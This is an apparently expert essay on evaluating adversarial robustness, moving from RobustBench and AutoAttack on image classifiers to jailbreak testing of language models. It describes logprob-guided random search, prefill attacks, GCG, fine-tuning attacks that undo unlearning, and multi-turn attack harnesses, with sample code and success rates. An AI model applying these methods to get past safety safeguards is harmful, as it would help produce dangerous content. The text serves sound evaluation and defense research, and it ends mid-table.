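The second rule bans randomness when the classifier runs. It excludes defenses such as ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Randomness makes the gradients noisy, and averaging them over many runs, the standard remedy, doesn't always work. Randomness also makes the robustness measure ambiguous, since a classifier may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

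This ban on randomized models looks stricter than necessary at first. Croce and Hein had tested nine such models with an adapted AutoAttack that averaged 20 gradients at each step. For all nine, they found lower accuracy than the original papers reported, and they concluded that AutoAttack was suitable for randomized defenses.

Later evidence supports the ban on randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) presents classifiers that resist gradient attacks even though every component is differentiable. Square Attack was still partly effective against them, but simple randomized ensembles of these classifiers defeated it and scored close to the best AutoAttack results on three datasets without being robust. The ban therefore protects Square Attack, the one attack in AutoAttack that can still work when gradients are misleading.

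Under the third rule, a classifier can't run an optimization loop while it classifies an image. Defense-GAN, for example, searches the outputs of an image-generating network for the one closest to the input, then classifies that image instead. An attacker who wants a gradient has to trace it back through every step of the search, which takes a lot of computation and often fails, so evaluators usually write a special loss by hand.

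According to RobustBench's documentation, some defenses with provable guarantees work even though they fall outside these rules. One is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The rules don't bar models just for having such guarantees. One on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.4 points. Such certainty comes with low accuracy on ordinary images, only 44.73% of which the model labels correctly.

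Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard. They preferred a reliable evaluation to one that accepts every defense and drastically overestimates the robustness of some, and they promised to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests appeared. I would defend this choice. Leaving out a defense such as Defense-GAN gives readers no information about its robustness, but it misleads fewer people than an inflated score would.

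### A defense that passed the rules and still fooled the test

RobustBench's rules admit some defenses whose gradients are misleading. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues published one called k-Winners-Take-All, in which each layer of the network keeps its *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the output changes abruptly and the gradients are a poor guide for an attack. The defense qualifies for RobustBench because its gradients aren't zero, the classifier isn't random and it runs no optimization loop.

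| Test of the k-Winners-Take-All model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28% |
| Under attack, as its developers reported | 52.4% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack, one run | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (all four combined) | 18.50% |
| One run of cross-entropy APGD and 30 of Square Attack | 7.40% |

FAB didn't lower the accuracy. The combined figure is lower than Square Attack's alone because the attacks succeeded on different images. Square Attack searches at random, so each restart gives it another chance to find a working perturbation, and 30 restarts cut the accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack's 18.50% therefore resulted from weak search, because its standard settings stopped after one try.

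The attack results also pointed to the problem, because Square Attack lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points after the three gradient attacks had finished. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so gradient attacks should normally do at least as well as Square Attack. Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack check for this sign automatically. It now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, which is more than 20 additional mistakes on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

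A defense that triggers the warning needs a closer look, but it isn't necessarily masking its gradients. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein found that Square Attack was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine models. The same threshold would probably flag many of them.

RobustBench also has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack or any other recorded attack. Outsiders can submit their own attacks. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on such submissions and didn't receive enough of them, so RobustBench runs a standard test on every model and adds results from stronger attacks when someone has found them.

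This column decides the ranking, and it affects the top places. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a model called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but it ranks second because an APGD attack with BPDA reduced its score to 73.10%. On the leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the same kind of attack cut another MeanSparse model from 44.78% to 42.25%, just behind a rival at 42.66%.

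Neither MeanSparse model carries the warning flag. The flag catches only failures that Square Attack can exploit, so its absence doesn't confirm a score. Most models have the same figure in both columns, which may mean that AutoAttack's estimate is close to the true robust accuracy or that nobody has tried very hard to find a stronger attack.

### Whether the rules picked the winners

As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the maximum norm listed 99 models. The top model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and labeled 93.68% of unperturbed images correctly. The lowest-ranked model, an ordinary classifier with no defense, had 94.78% accuracy without an attack and 0% under attack. For the Euclidean norm, the highest robust accuracy in RobustBench's documentation is 84.97%.

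Most of the progress has come from adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it to label the perturbed images correctly. An early version from 2018 scores 44.04%. By 2021 the best model had reached 66.56%, and Croce and colleagues observed that the top entries were still variants of adversarial training, with additions such as extra data. The current leader used 300 million synthetic images.

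No model on the list dates from after 2024. The leaderboard alone doesn't show whether researchers lost interest as the field moved to language models, a shift that Rando and colleagues describe, or whether the maintainers stopped adding entries. About a quarter of the images still fool the best model, on what Rando and colleagues call a toy problem.

Most of the evidence suggests that adversarial training would dominate even if RobustBench admitted the defenses its rules exclude. Croce and Hein's 2020 study included randomized models, which RobustBench excludes, and its most robust defenses were still variants of adversarial training.

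A later study tested defenses of the kind that the third rule excludes. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, suggested that RobustBench's restrictions might hold back the development of robust models unnecessarily. Francesco Croce had helped to write those restrictions. The team examined nine defenses that alter the image or the model while classifying, and attacked each with methods suited to it. Five of them show the range of results:

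| Defense | Reported | Re-tested | Underlying model alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All nine original papers had overestimated the robustness of their defenses. Four of the defenses made an already robust model slightly worse, and Croce, Gowal and colleagues concluded that none significantly improved on a static model. Score-based purification is the most interesting exception, because it raised an undefended model's robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%. An iterative defense can therefore add robustness, but the adversarially trained model from 2018 is more robust and runs far faster.

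The neural ODE defense also shows how a strong attack can become weak without anybody noticing. The defense has a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation step by step. Its developers ran AutoAttack on the underlying model and then tested the full defense on the resulting images. But AutoAttack returns the original image by default when it fails, and the underlying model withstood most of the attacks, so most of the "attacked" images were unchanged. In a re-run of this test, the defense scored 60.9%. The test clearly distorted the result, because the score fell to 52.2% when the team instead passed on strongly perturbed images, including those that hadn't fooled the underlying model.

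RobustBench lists a larger version of this defense, even though it uses an iterative solver. The larger version scores 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% under the best known attack, which is below the 66.56% of the model it was meant to improve.

The rules therefore seem to reflect which defenses worked more than they determined which ones did, at least up to 2022. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nine defenses are a small sample. Researchers also have less reason to improve a kind of defense that can't win a place on the main leaderboard, and we can't observe what they might otherwise have built.

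### One norm and one radius

The choice of perturbation set probably influenced the results more. Developers who train against changes of up to 8/255 get a model that resists those changes, and the leaderboard ranks models only on that resistance.

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including color changes, small spatial distortions and perturbations under several norms. They used each type at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. They also distinguished the attacks a developer knows about during training from those the model faces later, since a real attacker may use one the developer didn't prepare for.

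Raw accuracy isn't a fair way to compare a mild attack with a severe one. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy that they could get from any model trained against it:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (model's accuracy) / (best accuracy for that attack)

A model that scores 40% on an attack where the best model scores 50% gets a ratio of 80. The leaderboard reports the average and lowest ratios across all attacks.

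The models had made progress on average, but in the worst case all of them did worse than random guessing. The worst-case result is less serious than it sounds, because the worst of 180 attacks is likely to be one of the strongest settings, and a large enough perturbation defeats any classifier. The more useful finding is that trends from research on single attacks didn't always hold across several. A developer who picks a training method from RobustBench can't assume that it is also the best choice against other kinds of attack.

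In an example from RobustBench's documentation, an ordinary classifier correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across the whole set of corruptions, but a buyer of cameras for self-driving cars would want to know that these models did worse in fog.

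Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. The three admission rules mostly excluded defenses that turned out to be weak. The perturbation set is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to rely on a top-ranked model, because it excludes attacks that work on those models.

### Are the perturbations too easy to detect?

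Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues object in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong. They argue that a change of 8/255 leaves such obvious traces that a simple detector could block nearly all of the attacks in practice.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into patterns of different frequencies, and learns which frequencies give an attack away. They then counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and escaped the detector:

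success under detection = (attack success rate) × (share of attacks that the detector misses)

On CIFAR-10, a version of the detector that also examined the classifier's internal features missed 0.33% of AutoAttack's images. It missed 47% of the images from DeepFool and about 41% from the Carlini–Wagner attack, two older methods. All three attacks had fooled the classifier every time. AutoAttack also became easier to detect at higher resolutions, while the two older attacks remained hard to detect.

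The comparison is less damaging than it looks. Lorenz and colleagues attacked ordinary classifiers with no adversarial training, which fail after very small changes. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that works, whereas APGD tries to maximize the loss within the limit. Against an undefended model, APGD therefore makes larger changes than it needs to, and these are easier to detect. Lorenz and colleagues did repeat the test with smaller limits and found that AutoAttack still did worse than other attacks. But the models near the top of RobustBench resist many small changes, and it isn't clear that a subtle attack would have much success against them.

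The larger problem is that the 0.33% comes only from attacks that did not try to avoid the detector. A white-box attacker could search for an image that fools both the detector and the classifier. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that early detectors of small image perturbations proved largely ineffective.

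Lorenz and colleagues identify a real gap in RobustBench's interface, which accepts only classifiers that assign every image to one of the classes. A system that flags an image as suspicious instead of labeling it can't be entered, even if withholding a label would be sensible.

### What carries over to language models

RobustBench depends on several conditions that evaluators of language models don't have. Schwinn and colleagues and Rando and colleagues, writing independently in 2025, describe much the same differences:

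| | Image classifiers on RobustBench | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | The label is wrong | A judge considers the reply harmful |
| Permitted inputs | Changes up to a fixed size | Usually any text |
| Access | Full, including the weights | Often only a provider's interface |
| Standard attack | AutoAttack | No accepted equivalent |
| Attack on an undefended model | Succeeds on every image | Often fails on many requests |
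| Reruns | The model stays the same | Providers may change it without notice |

The biggest problem with text is the lack of an agreed set of allowed perturbations. An evaluator of image classifiers can check with simple arithmetic whether an attack was allowed. No similar measure works for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while rewriting every word can preserve it.

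Language models also lack a dependable attack, which is almost as serious a problem. On RobustBench, the undefended classifier ranks last with 0% robust accuracy, which confirms that AutoAttack works. Automated attacks on language models typically succeed well under 100% of the time, even against models with no added defense, and people attacking by hand often do better. A low success rate could therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is poor. Researchers have proposed counterparts of AutoAttack for language models, but evaluators can't yet rely on any of them the way RobustBench relies on AutoAttack.

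RobustBench's warning flag doesn't transfer well to text either. It relies on the assumption that attacks with gradients should beat attacks without them. Gradients are much less useful for text because an attacker can change it only in whole tokens. It is therefore not unusual for a black-box attack to beat a gradient attack, and a direct copy of the flag would constantly raise false alarms.

RobustBench's admission rules would exclude too many of the systems people use. Outsiders often can't turn off the random sampling in commercial chatbots, so a ban on randomness would rule out many of them. Products also surround the model with filters and monitoring, which an outside evaluator may not be able to see, let alone compute gradients through.

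A benchmark that uses a judge to score language models' replies needs a rule that RobustBench doesn't, because CIFAR-10 comes with correct labels. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer could build the judge into their product and block every reply it flags as harmful. The product would then get a perfect score, however many harmful replies the judge missed. The benchmark could exclude entries that use its judge, much as RobustBench excludes randomized classifiers.

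Other parts of RobustBench would be easy to adopt. A language-model benchmark can report the result of its standard attack beside the best known result, and invite outsiders to lower it. It can also decline to score systems that its harness can't test. For example, a benchmark that sends isolated prompts should not score a product whose main defense is monitoring users for suspicious behavior over several weeks.

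Outside attacks may be harder to attract for language models, though. Researchers eventually broke more than 50 published image defenses, often with existing methods. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that this will happen on the same scale with language models, because they are expensive to run and good attacks take a lot of human work. The "best known" column would then stay empty for many entries, and readers might mistake the missing results for confirmation that the defenses are robust.

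Schwinn and colleagues suggest recreating some of RobustBench's favorable conditions. A developer could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a secret input. The evaluator would know that a successful attack exists, so any failure to find one would show that the search was too weak. The evaluator also wouldn't need a judge, because the reply either contains the key or doesn't.

The main objection to such simplified tests is that they can miss attacks that work on real models. People have found simple rewordings of harmful requests that worked on most leading models. Automated attacks had missed these rewordings, and a hidden-key test wouldn't have revealed them either. Such a test can show whether one search method is better than another, but a company still has to test its actual product against people who are free to try something new.

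## Choosing the attacker's access: text, scores, gradients or weights

RobustBench can assume white-box access because it tests classifiers whose weights it has. People who evaluate language models have to decide how much access the attacker has. Some attackers can read only the model's output text. Others can also see its token probabilities, inspect its internals, or change a copy of it. The harness has to provide whatever access the threat model includes.

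### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the testing techniques that become possible as access widens. The table below adapts that list.

| What the attacker can do | Attacks this adds | How they use the access |
|---|---|---|
| Send text and read the replies | Hand-written prompts, prompts that another model rewrites, attacks transferred from other models | Each reply shows whether the last attempt worked |
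| See token probabilities | Guided random search | The search keeps changes that make compliance likelier, even while the model still refuses |
| Compute gradients and read internal states | Gradient search over text, disturbances to internal states | The gradient suggests which changes to try |
| Change the weights | Fine-tuning, pruning, deleting the mechanism behind refusals | The attacker can then ask for harmful content directly |

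An attacker's knowledge of the defense is separate from their access to the model. Casper and colleagues call access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results "outside-the-box" access. An attacker with only a chat window may have read a paper that explains exactly how the product's filter works. Having the weights does not necessarily tell an attacker why the model refuses.

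Knowing how a model was trained to resist attacks can help an attacker more than having its gradients. R2D2's developers trained it to withstand GCG, the white-box attack that appends a string to a harmful request. GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests, even with access to the model's gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one structure, a request followed by a string. They used a prompt with a different structure and succeeded on 90% of requests without any search. The two figures come from different sets of requests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

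An attacker may also have more access than a product's owner expects. In the online shop's threat model, attackers have no access to weights. They can't get the weights from the shop's servers, but the chatbot runs on an open-weight model that anyone can download. An attacker could run a gradient search on a downloaded copy and paste the result into the chat window. The search would have used the right model, though the shop's system prompt and filters might still stop the attack. Fine-tuning a private copy, however, wouldn't get anyone a refund, because it wouldn't change the shop's copy. Altered copies are mainly a problem for the developer who releases the weights and for the people those copies could help to harm.

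### Token probabilities and random search

Suppose a model refuses a request, the attacker changes a few words, and the model refuses again. The two replies look much alike, so the attacker can't tell from the text whether the change helped. Token probabilities can show that it did. For example, the change might have raised the probability that the reply opens with "Sure" from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The model would still refuse almost every time, but the natural log of that probability would have risen from −13.8 to −9.2, so the attacker would know to keep the change.

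In a paper first posted in 2024, Andriushchenko and his co-authors used log-probabilities to guide a random search. They put the harmful request into a hand-written template and add a string of 25 tokens. At each step, the search replaces a few neighboring tokens at random and keeps the new string if it raises the log-probability of the desired opening word. The search runs for up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts. For difficult requests, it can start from a string that already worked on an easier one, which is called self-transfer. The method works much as Square Attack does on images.

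"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" tested its attack on 50 harmful requests. Against Llama-2-Chat-7B, the handwritten prompt template alone never worked. Adding random search, which uses token probabilities to find a suffix for the prompt, raised the success rate to 50%. Self-transfer, which starts the search from a suffix that worked on another request, raised it to 100%. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the rate went from 28% with the template to 96% with search and self-transfer. GPT-4o resisted the standard template even with random search, so the researchers rewrote the template by hand, using the probabilities to see which wording helped. The new template worked on 72% of requests, and adding search brought this to 100%. OpenAI's interface showed only the 20 most likely tokens and returned slightly different probabilities for identical queries, but the attack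 still worked.

Anthropic didn't reveal token probabilities, so the search couldn't run on its Claude models. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead tried strings they had found on GPT-4, which worked on almost every request against some Claude models but on none against Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's interface also let users prefill the opening words of a reply, and prefilling made the attack succeed on every request against Claude 3 Opus. An evaluator whose harness couldn't prefill might have concluded that Claude 3 Opus was the safest of these models.

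Providers have since removed or restricted many of these features. OpenAI changed logit bias, which makes chosen tokens more or less likely, so that it no longer affects the reported probabilities. This broke two earlier attacks. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts lists both token probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. However, users in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reported that GPT-5.1 still returned some probabilities. Prefilling stopped working with Claude 4.6, according to a changelog from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

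These changes make the original attacks much harder for outsiders. An attacker could still estimate the probability of an opening word by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting how often the reply starts with that word. But a word with a probability of one in a million would appear so rarely that the search could hardly begin.

They also make old and new results hard to compare. If an evaluator reruns the 2024 attack on a current hosted model without token probabilities, a lower success rate doesn't show that the model has improved. The developer's own staff can still see the probabilities and run the search as designed. Anyone with an open-weight model can do the same, and can also prefill responses easily. A report on a hosted model should give the test date and list the available interface features, because providers can easily remove or restore them.

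### Why gradients help less with text

Gradient attacks rely on an approximation. If *e* is the input and *d* is a change to it, then

*L*(*e* + *d*) ≈ *L*(*e*) + ∇*L*(*e*) · *d*

where *L* is the loss that the attacker wants to change. The approximation is good when *d* is small. An attacker on an image can shift every pixel slightly, compute a new gradient and repeat, so the gradient remains a useful guide throughout.

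With text, *e* consists of the numbers that represent each token. A change is usable only if it produces exactly the numbers for another token, which may be far away. An attacker can't type something halfway between "cat" and "treaty". GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on a sample of them to see which helps the attack most. Casper and colleagues describe other workarounds, such as searching over the numbers freely and then moving to the nearest real token, but none makes text as easy to search as pixels.

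The results on Llama-2-Chat-7B suggest that gradients gave attackers little advantage. On the same 50 requests, GCG succeeded 54% of the time using gradients, while random search with a hand-written template succeeded 50% of the time without them. Adding self-transfer raised the latter to 100%. Because only random search had the template, these results don't isolate the effect of gradients, but they do suggest that a good starting point mattered more.

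When a report describes a language-model test as "white-box", readers should ask which attacks used the access and how well they worked. If GCG was the only such attack, the test may have been weaker than a few hours of testing with hand-written prompts. An evaluator who has the weights should also run the best attacks that don't need them.

### Black-box attacks on robust image classifiers

For image classifiers, white-box access makes a large difference, especially on models trained to resist attack. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with changes to each pixel limited to 4/255. Some attacks used only the target's answers to queries. Others started with a surrogate, a separate model whose gradients the attacker can compute.

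TREMBA, one of the strongest black-box attacks, succeeded on 89.56% of images against an ordinary network but only 3.56% against an adversarially trained network of the same design. The best black-box attack on the adversarially trained network, Square Attack, succeeded on about 16% of images, while AutoAttack, which has white-box access, succeeded on 43.84%. An evaluator who ran only black-box attacks would have missed most of the images that a white-box attacker could make the network misclassify.

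Models that did better against AutoAttack, the white-box test, still tended to do better against black-box attacks, although the trend flattened out among the best models. One exception combined a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second of the nine models on RobustBench's measure, yet several black-box attacks worked better on it than on much simpler adversarially trained models. Djilani and colleagues suspect this was because its ordinary network resembled the surrogates. AutoAttack had the highest success rate on every model, but the models ranked differently against it than against black-box attacks.

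The success rate of a black-box attack also depends partly on which surrogate models the attacker has. Against one of the most robust models, an attack called BASES succeeded 1.26% of the time with ordinary surrogates and 12.55% when some of the surrogates were robust. Against an undefended model, robust surrogates made the same attack much less successful. A real attacker may have better surrogates than the evaluator.

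### When the attacker can change the weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't stop users from retraining the model. A harness that accepts only prompts can't express this attack, because the attacker produces a new model instead of a new input. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that HarmBench, for example, covers only prompt-based attacks.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of attack on the same models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods of unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They took a model from each of eight stages of training per method, which gave them 64, and added one that other researchers had released. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice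 test on hazardous biology where guessing scores about 25%. They tested each model with five attacks through text and six that tampered with its weights or internal states.

The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Model | Score before attack | After the best text attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
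| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that representation rerouting had appeared to remove under the text attacks. Two of the five text attacks used gradients, so an evaluator who ran only the text attacks could have called the test white-box and reported that the knowledge was gone. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR was the most resistant, but it had badly damaged the model, whose conversation score fell from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10.

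The model probably already had the hazardous knowledge before it was fine-tuned on biology papers, rather than learning the answers from them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) give good evidence for this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned a TAR model only on the material its developers had meant it to keep, which shouldn't have contained the hazardous knowledge, and its WMDP-Bio score largely recovered.

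Qi and colleagues also showed how easily a fine-tuning test can overstate robustness. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, called it the first method to prove robust under the paper's own red-teaming and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks with the original code, changing it only to shuffle the training data, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The best run of each attack raised the score from about 25% to over 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. The original harness could have run these attacks, so the original test missed them because its search was weak.

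They then looked into why some runs failed. TAR caused enormous gradients in the first few steps, which seemed to wreck the model before it could relearn anything. So they started with a very small step size and increased it gradually, as is common in training. With the same access as before but a better understanding of the defense, they could then attack it reliably.

Qi and colleagues got correct answers from an earlier version of TAR without changing its weights. The model scored at about chance on the standard test, which compares its scores for the letters A to D as the first token of its answer. When they put the questions into Llama's usual chat format and read the whole reply, it got more than 45% right.

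The original paper's average over 28 "adversaries" was also less broad than it sounds, because in the biology tests 20 of the 28 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. An attacker would choose the settings that worked. Qi and colleagues recommend claims like the rating on a safe, which might certify that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The equivalent claim for a model would state which kinds of modification were tested and how much effort went into each.

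Later work has strengthened the case for such limits. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defenses against harmful fine-tuning on four models at three learning rates, in 72 runs. It kept the attack the same but let it continue for three passes through the data. Every model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defense kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs the model lost general ability as it became more harmful, which is part of what such defenses are meant to cause.

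Loss of ability also matters for scoring, because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer write a coherent answer isn't much use to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only attacks that cut a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. The worst attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

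A fine-tuning test can also leave out attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) applied well-known techniques that involve no fine-tuning to models with fine-tuning defenses. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The developers of the defenses had assumed that an attacker would need to teach the model harmful behavior, but the model had already learned much of it before they added the defense.

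One response is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained this way resisted tampering in tests of up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that those steps cost only about $200. The model was small, and according to the post, nobody has rigorously studied how the cost grows with model size. A report should give both the number of steps and the cost, because 10,000 steps sounds like a much bigger obstacle than $200.

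The threat model for an open-weight release normally includes attackers who can change the weights. Yet *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards. The next month, OpenAI published a study of that question for its own open-weight models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025).

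### Testing with more access than attackers have

It is less obvious that anyone should run such tests on a model whose weights will stay private. Casper and colleagues argue that they should, and the argument begins with the bound on robustness. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker with a chat window can do. So:

true ASR with text only ≤ true ASR with white-box access

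If a strong white-box evaluation finds few successful attacks, a text-only attacker probably won't find many either. This isn't certain, because evaluators measure only a lower bound on how often white-box attacks can succeed, and a poor search can put that measurement below the success rate of text-only attacks, as happened with R2D2.

Che and colleagues tested how often fine-tuning attacks do at least as well as text attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of their 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a set of secret attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. These results support using tampering attacks such as fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, but all the models came from one Llama model, and others may behave differently.

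Real attackers also have more than the target's text to work with. Several effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on open models. An evaluator who imitates this has to guess which surrogate models attackers will use, and RobustBlack shows that the results depend heavily on that choice. An evaluator who uses the target's own gradients doesn't have to guess. Attackers may also get more than text access to the target itself, since someone could steal private weights and some companies let customers fine-tune models they can't download.

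Developers understandably worry that an auditor with a copy of the weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work without a copy. A developer can let them compute gradients and run fine-tuning through a restricted interface, or invite them to work on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts can add penalties, as in financial auditing. These measures address much of this concern, but some combinations of internal data could still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and Casper and colleagues describe the design of a secure and flexible interface as an open research problem.

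Che and colleagues found that their tampering attacks took less computation than the leading text attacks, which weakens the objection that tampering takes too many resources. A thorough search takes more computation, since nine attacks with 40 settings each make 360 trials per model. The developer can save auditors a lot of time by sharing working training code, which may have taken its own engineers weeks or months to get right.

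The most serious objection to testing with internal access is that it is unrealistic. mathbabe, who audits algorithms for a living, dismisses the paper in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) as what happens when academics write about work mostly done outside academia. An auditor of a deployed product has good reason to test it from outside, because the product includes filters, a system prompt and perhaps human review, and a gradient attack on the bare model bypasses all of them. Disturbing a model's internal states may also produce a failure that no typed message could cause.

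I think these are reasons to run both kinds of test and to interpret white-box successes carefully. A white-box success gives the evaluator a weakness to look for through the real interface. If nobody can reproduce the failure there, it doesn't count as breaking the product under its stated threat model, though it may still indicate what would happen if the weights leaked. The report should give a separate figure for each level of access, so that attacks no customer could carry out don't count against the product.

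## Choosing between single prompts, conversations and repeated search

An attacker who has only a chat window can send one message, hold a long conversation, or open a new chat after each refusal and try something else. Researchers often call the last two "multi-turn", although the target has access to the attacker's earlier messages only in the long conversation.

### Who remembers what

In a conversation, the target receives the earlier messages along with each new one, so the attacker can build on what the target has already said. In a search, the target receives each prompt with a blank history, but the attacker uses the target's earlier replies to write the next prompt. With independent retries, the target also starts with a blank history each time, and the attacker resends a prompt or writes a new one without looking at the earlier replies, in the hope that another attempt will succeed.

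A harness can offer all of these with two switches:

```python
def run(target, attack, judge, goal, limit,
        target_remembers, attacker_remembers):
    log = []                                  # (prompt, reply) pairs
    for step in range(limit):
        prompt = attack(goal, step, log if attacker_remembers else [])
        reply = target(prompt, log if target_remembers else [])
        log.append((prompt, reply))
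        if judge(goal, reply):
            return 1                          # stop at the first success
    return 0
```

| Target remembers | Attacker remembers | What the harness runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A conversation, as in Crescendo |
| No | Yes | A search, as in PAIR |
| No | No | Independent retries |
| Yes | No | A script, with every message written in advance |

With a limit of one step, all four rows reduce to the seven-line harness. HarmBench lets an attack search while it prepares a prompt, but the target retains no context from earlier queries.

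A paper's "single-turn" or "multi-turn" label doesn't reliably show which row an attack belongs to. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) lists PAIR as single-turn because its history "remains invisible to the target model". Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, list the same attack as multi-turn. Jain and colleagues put "multi-turn" in their benchmark's subtitle, but their target normally starts each round with a blank history.

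Letting an attacker see the target's replies during a conversation helps only if the attacker can make good use of them. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the best script they tested, which can't react to replies, succeeded on 54.8% of requests against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the best existing attack that reads the replies succeeded on 43.8%. Their own attacker, which they trained to read the replies and decide when to stop, reached 76.0%.

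Some attacks mix conversation and search. A program that calls a model through a provider's interface usually sends the whole message history each time, so it can delete an exchange that ended in a refusal. The target then no longer has the refusal in its context, while the attacker keeps a record of it. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds an attack around this difference, which it calls asymmetric memory. The code above can't express the attack, because both sides share one log. A customer typing into a product that stores its own history may not be able to carry it out either.

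### What the 2024 human study changed

In 2024, developers tested most defenses with automated attacks that sent a single prompt. Li and colleagues instead hired experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and gave them a chat window. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, and the 240 harmful requests came from HarmBench. If the first red teamer only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A language model then checked the successes that human reviewers had approved.

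The team also ran six automated single-prompt attacks on three of the defenses. In the right-hand column, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks worked.

| Defense | People in conversation | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
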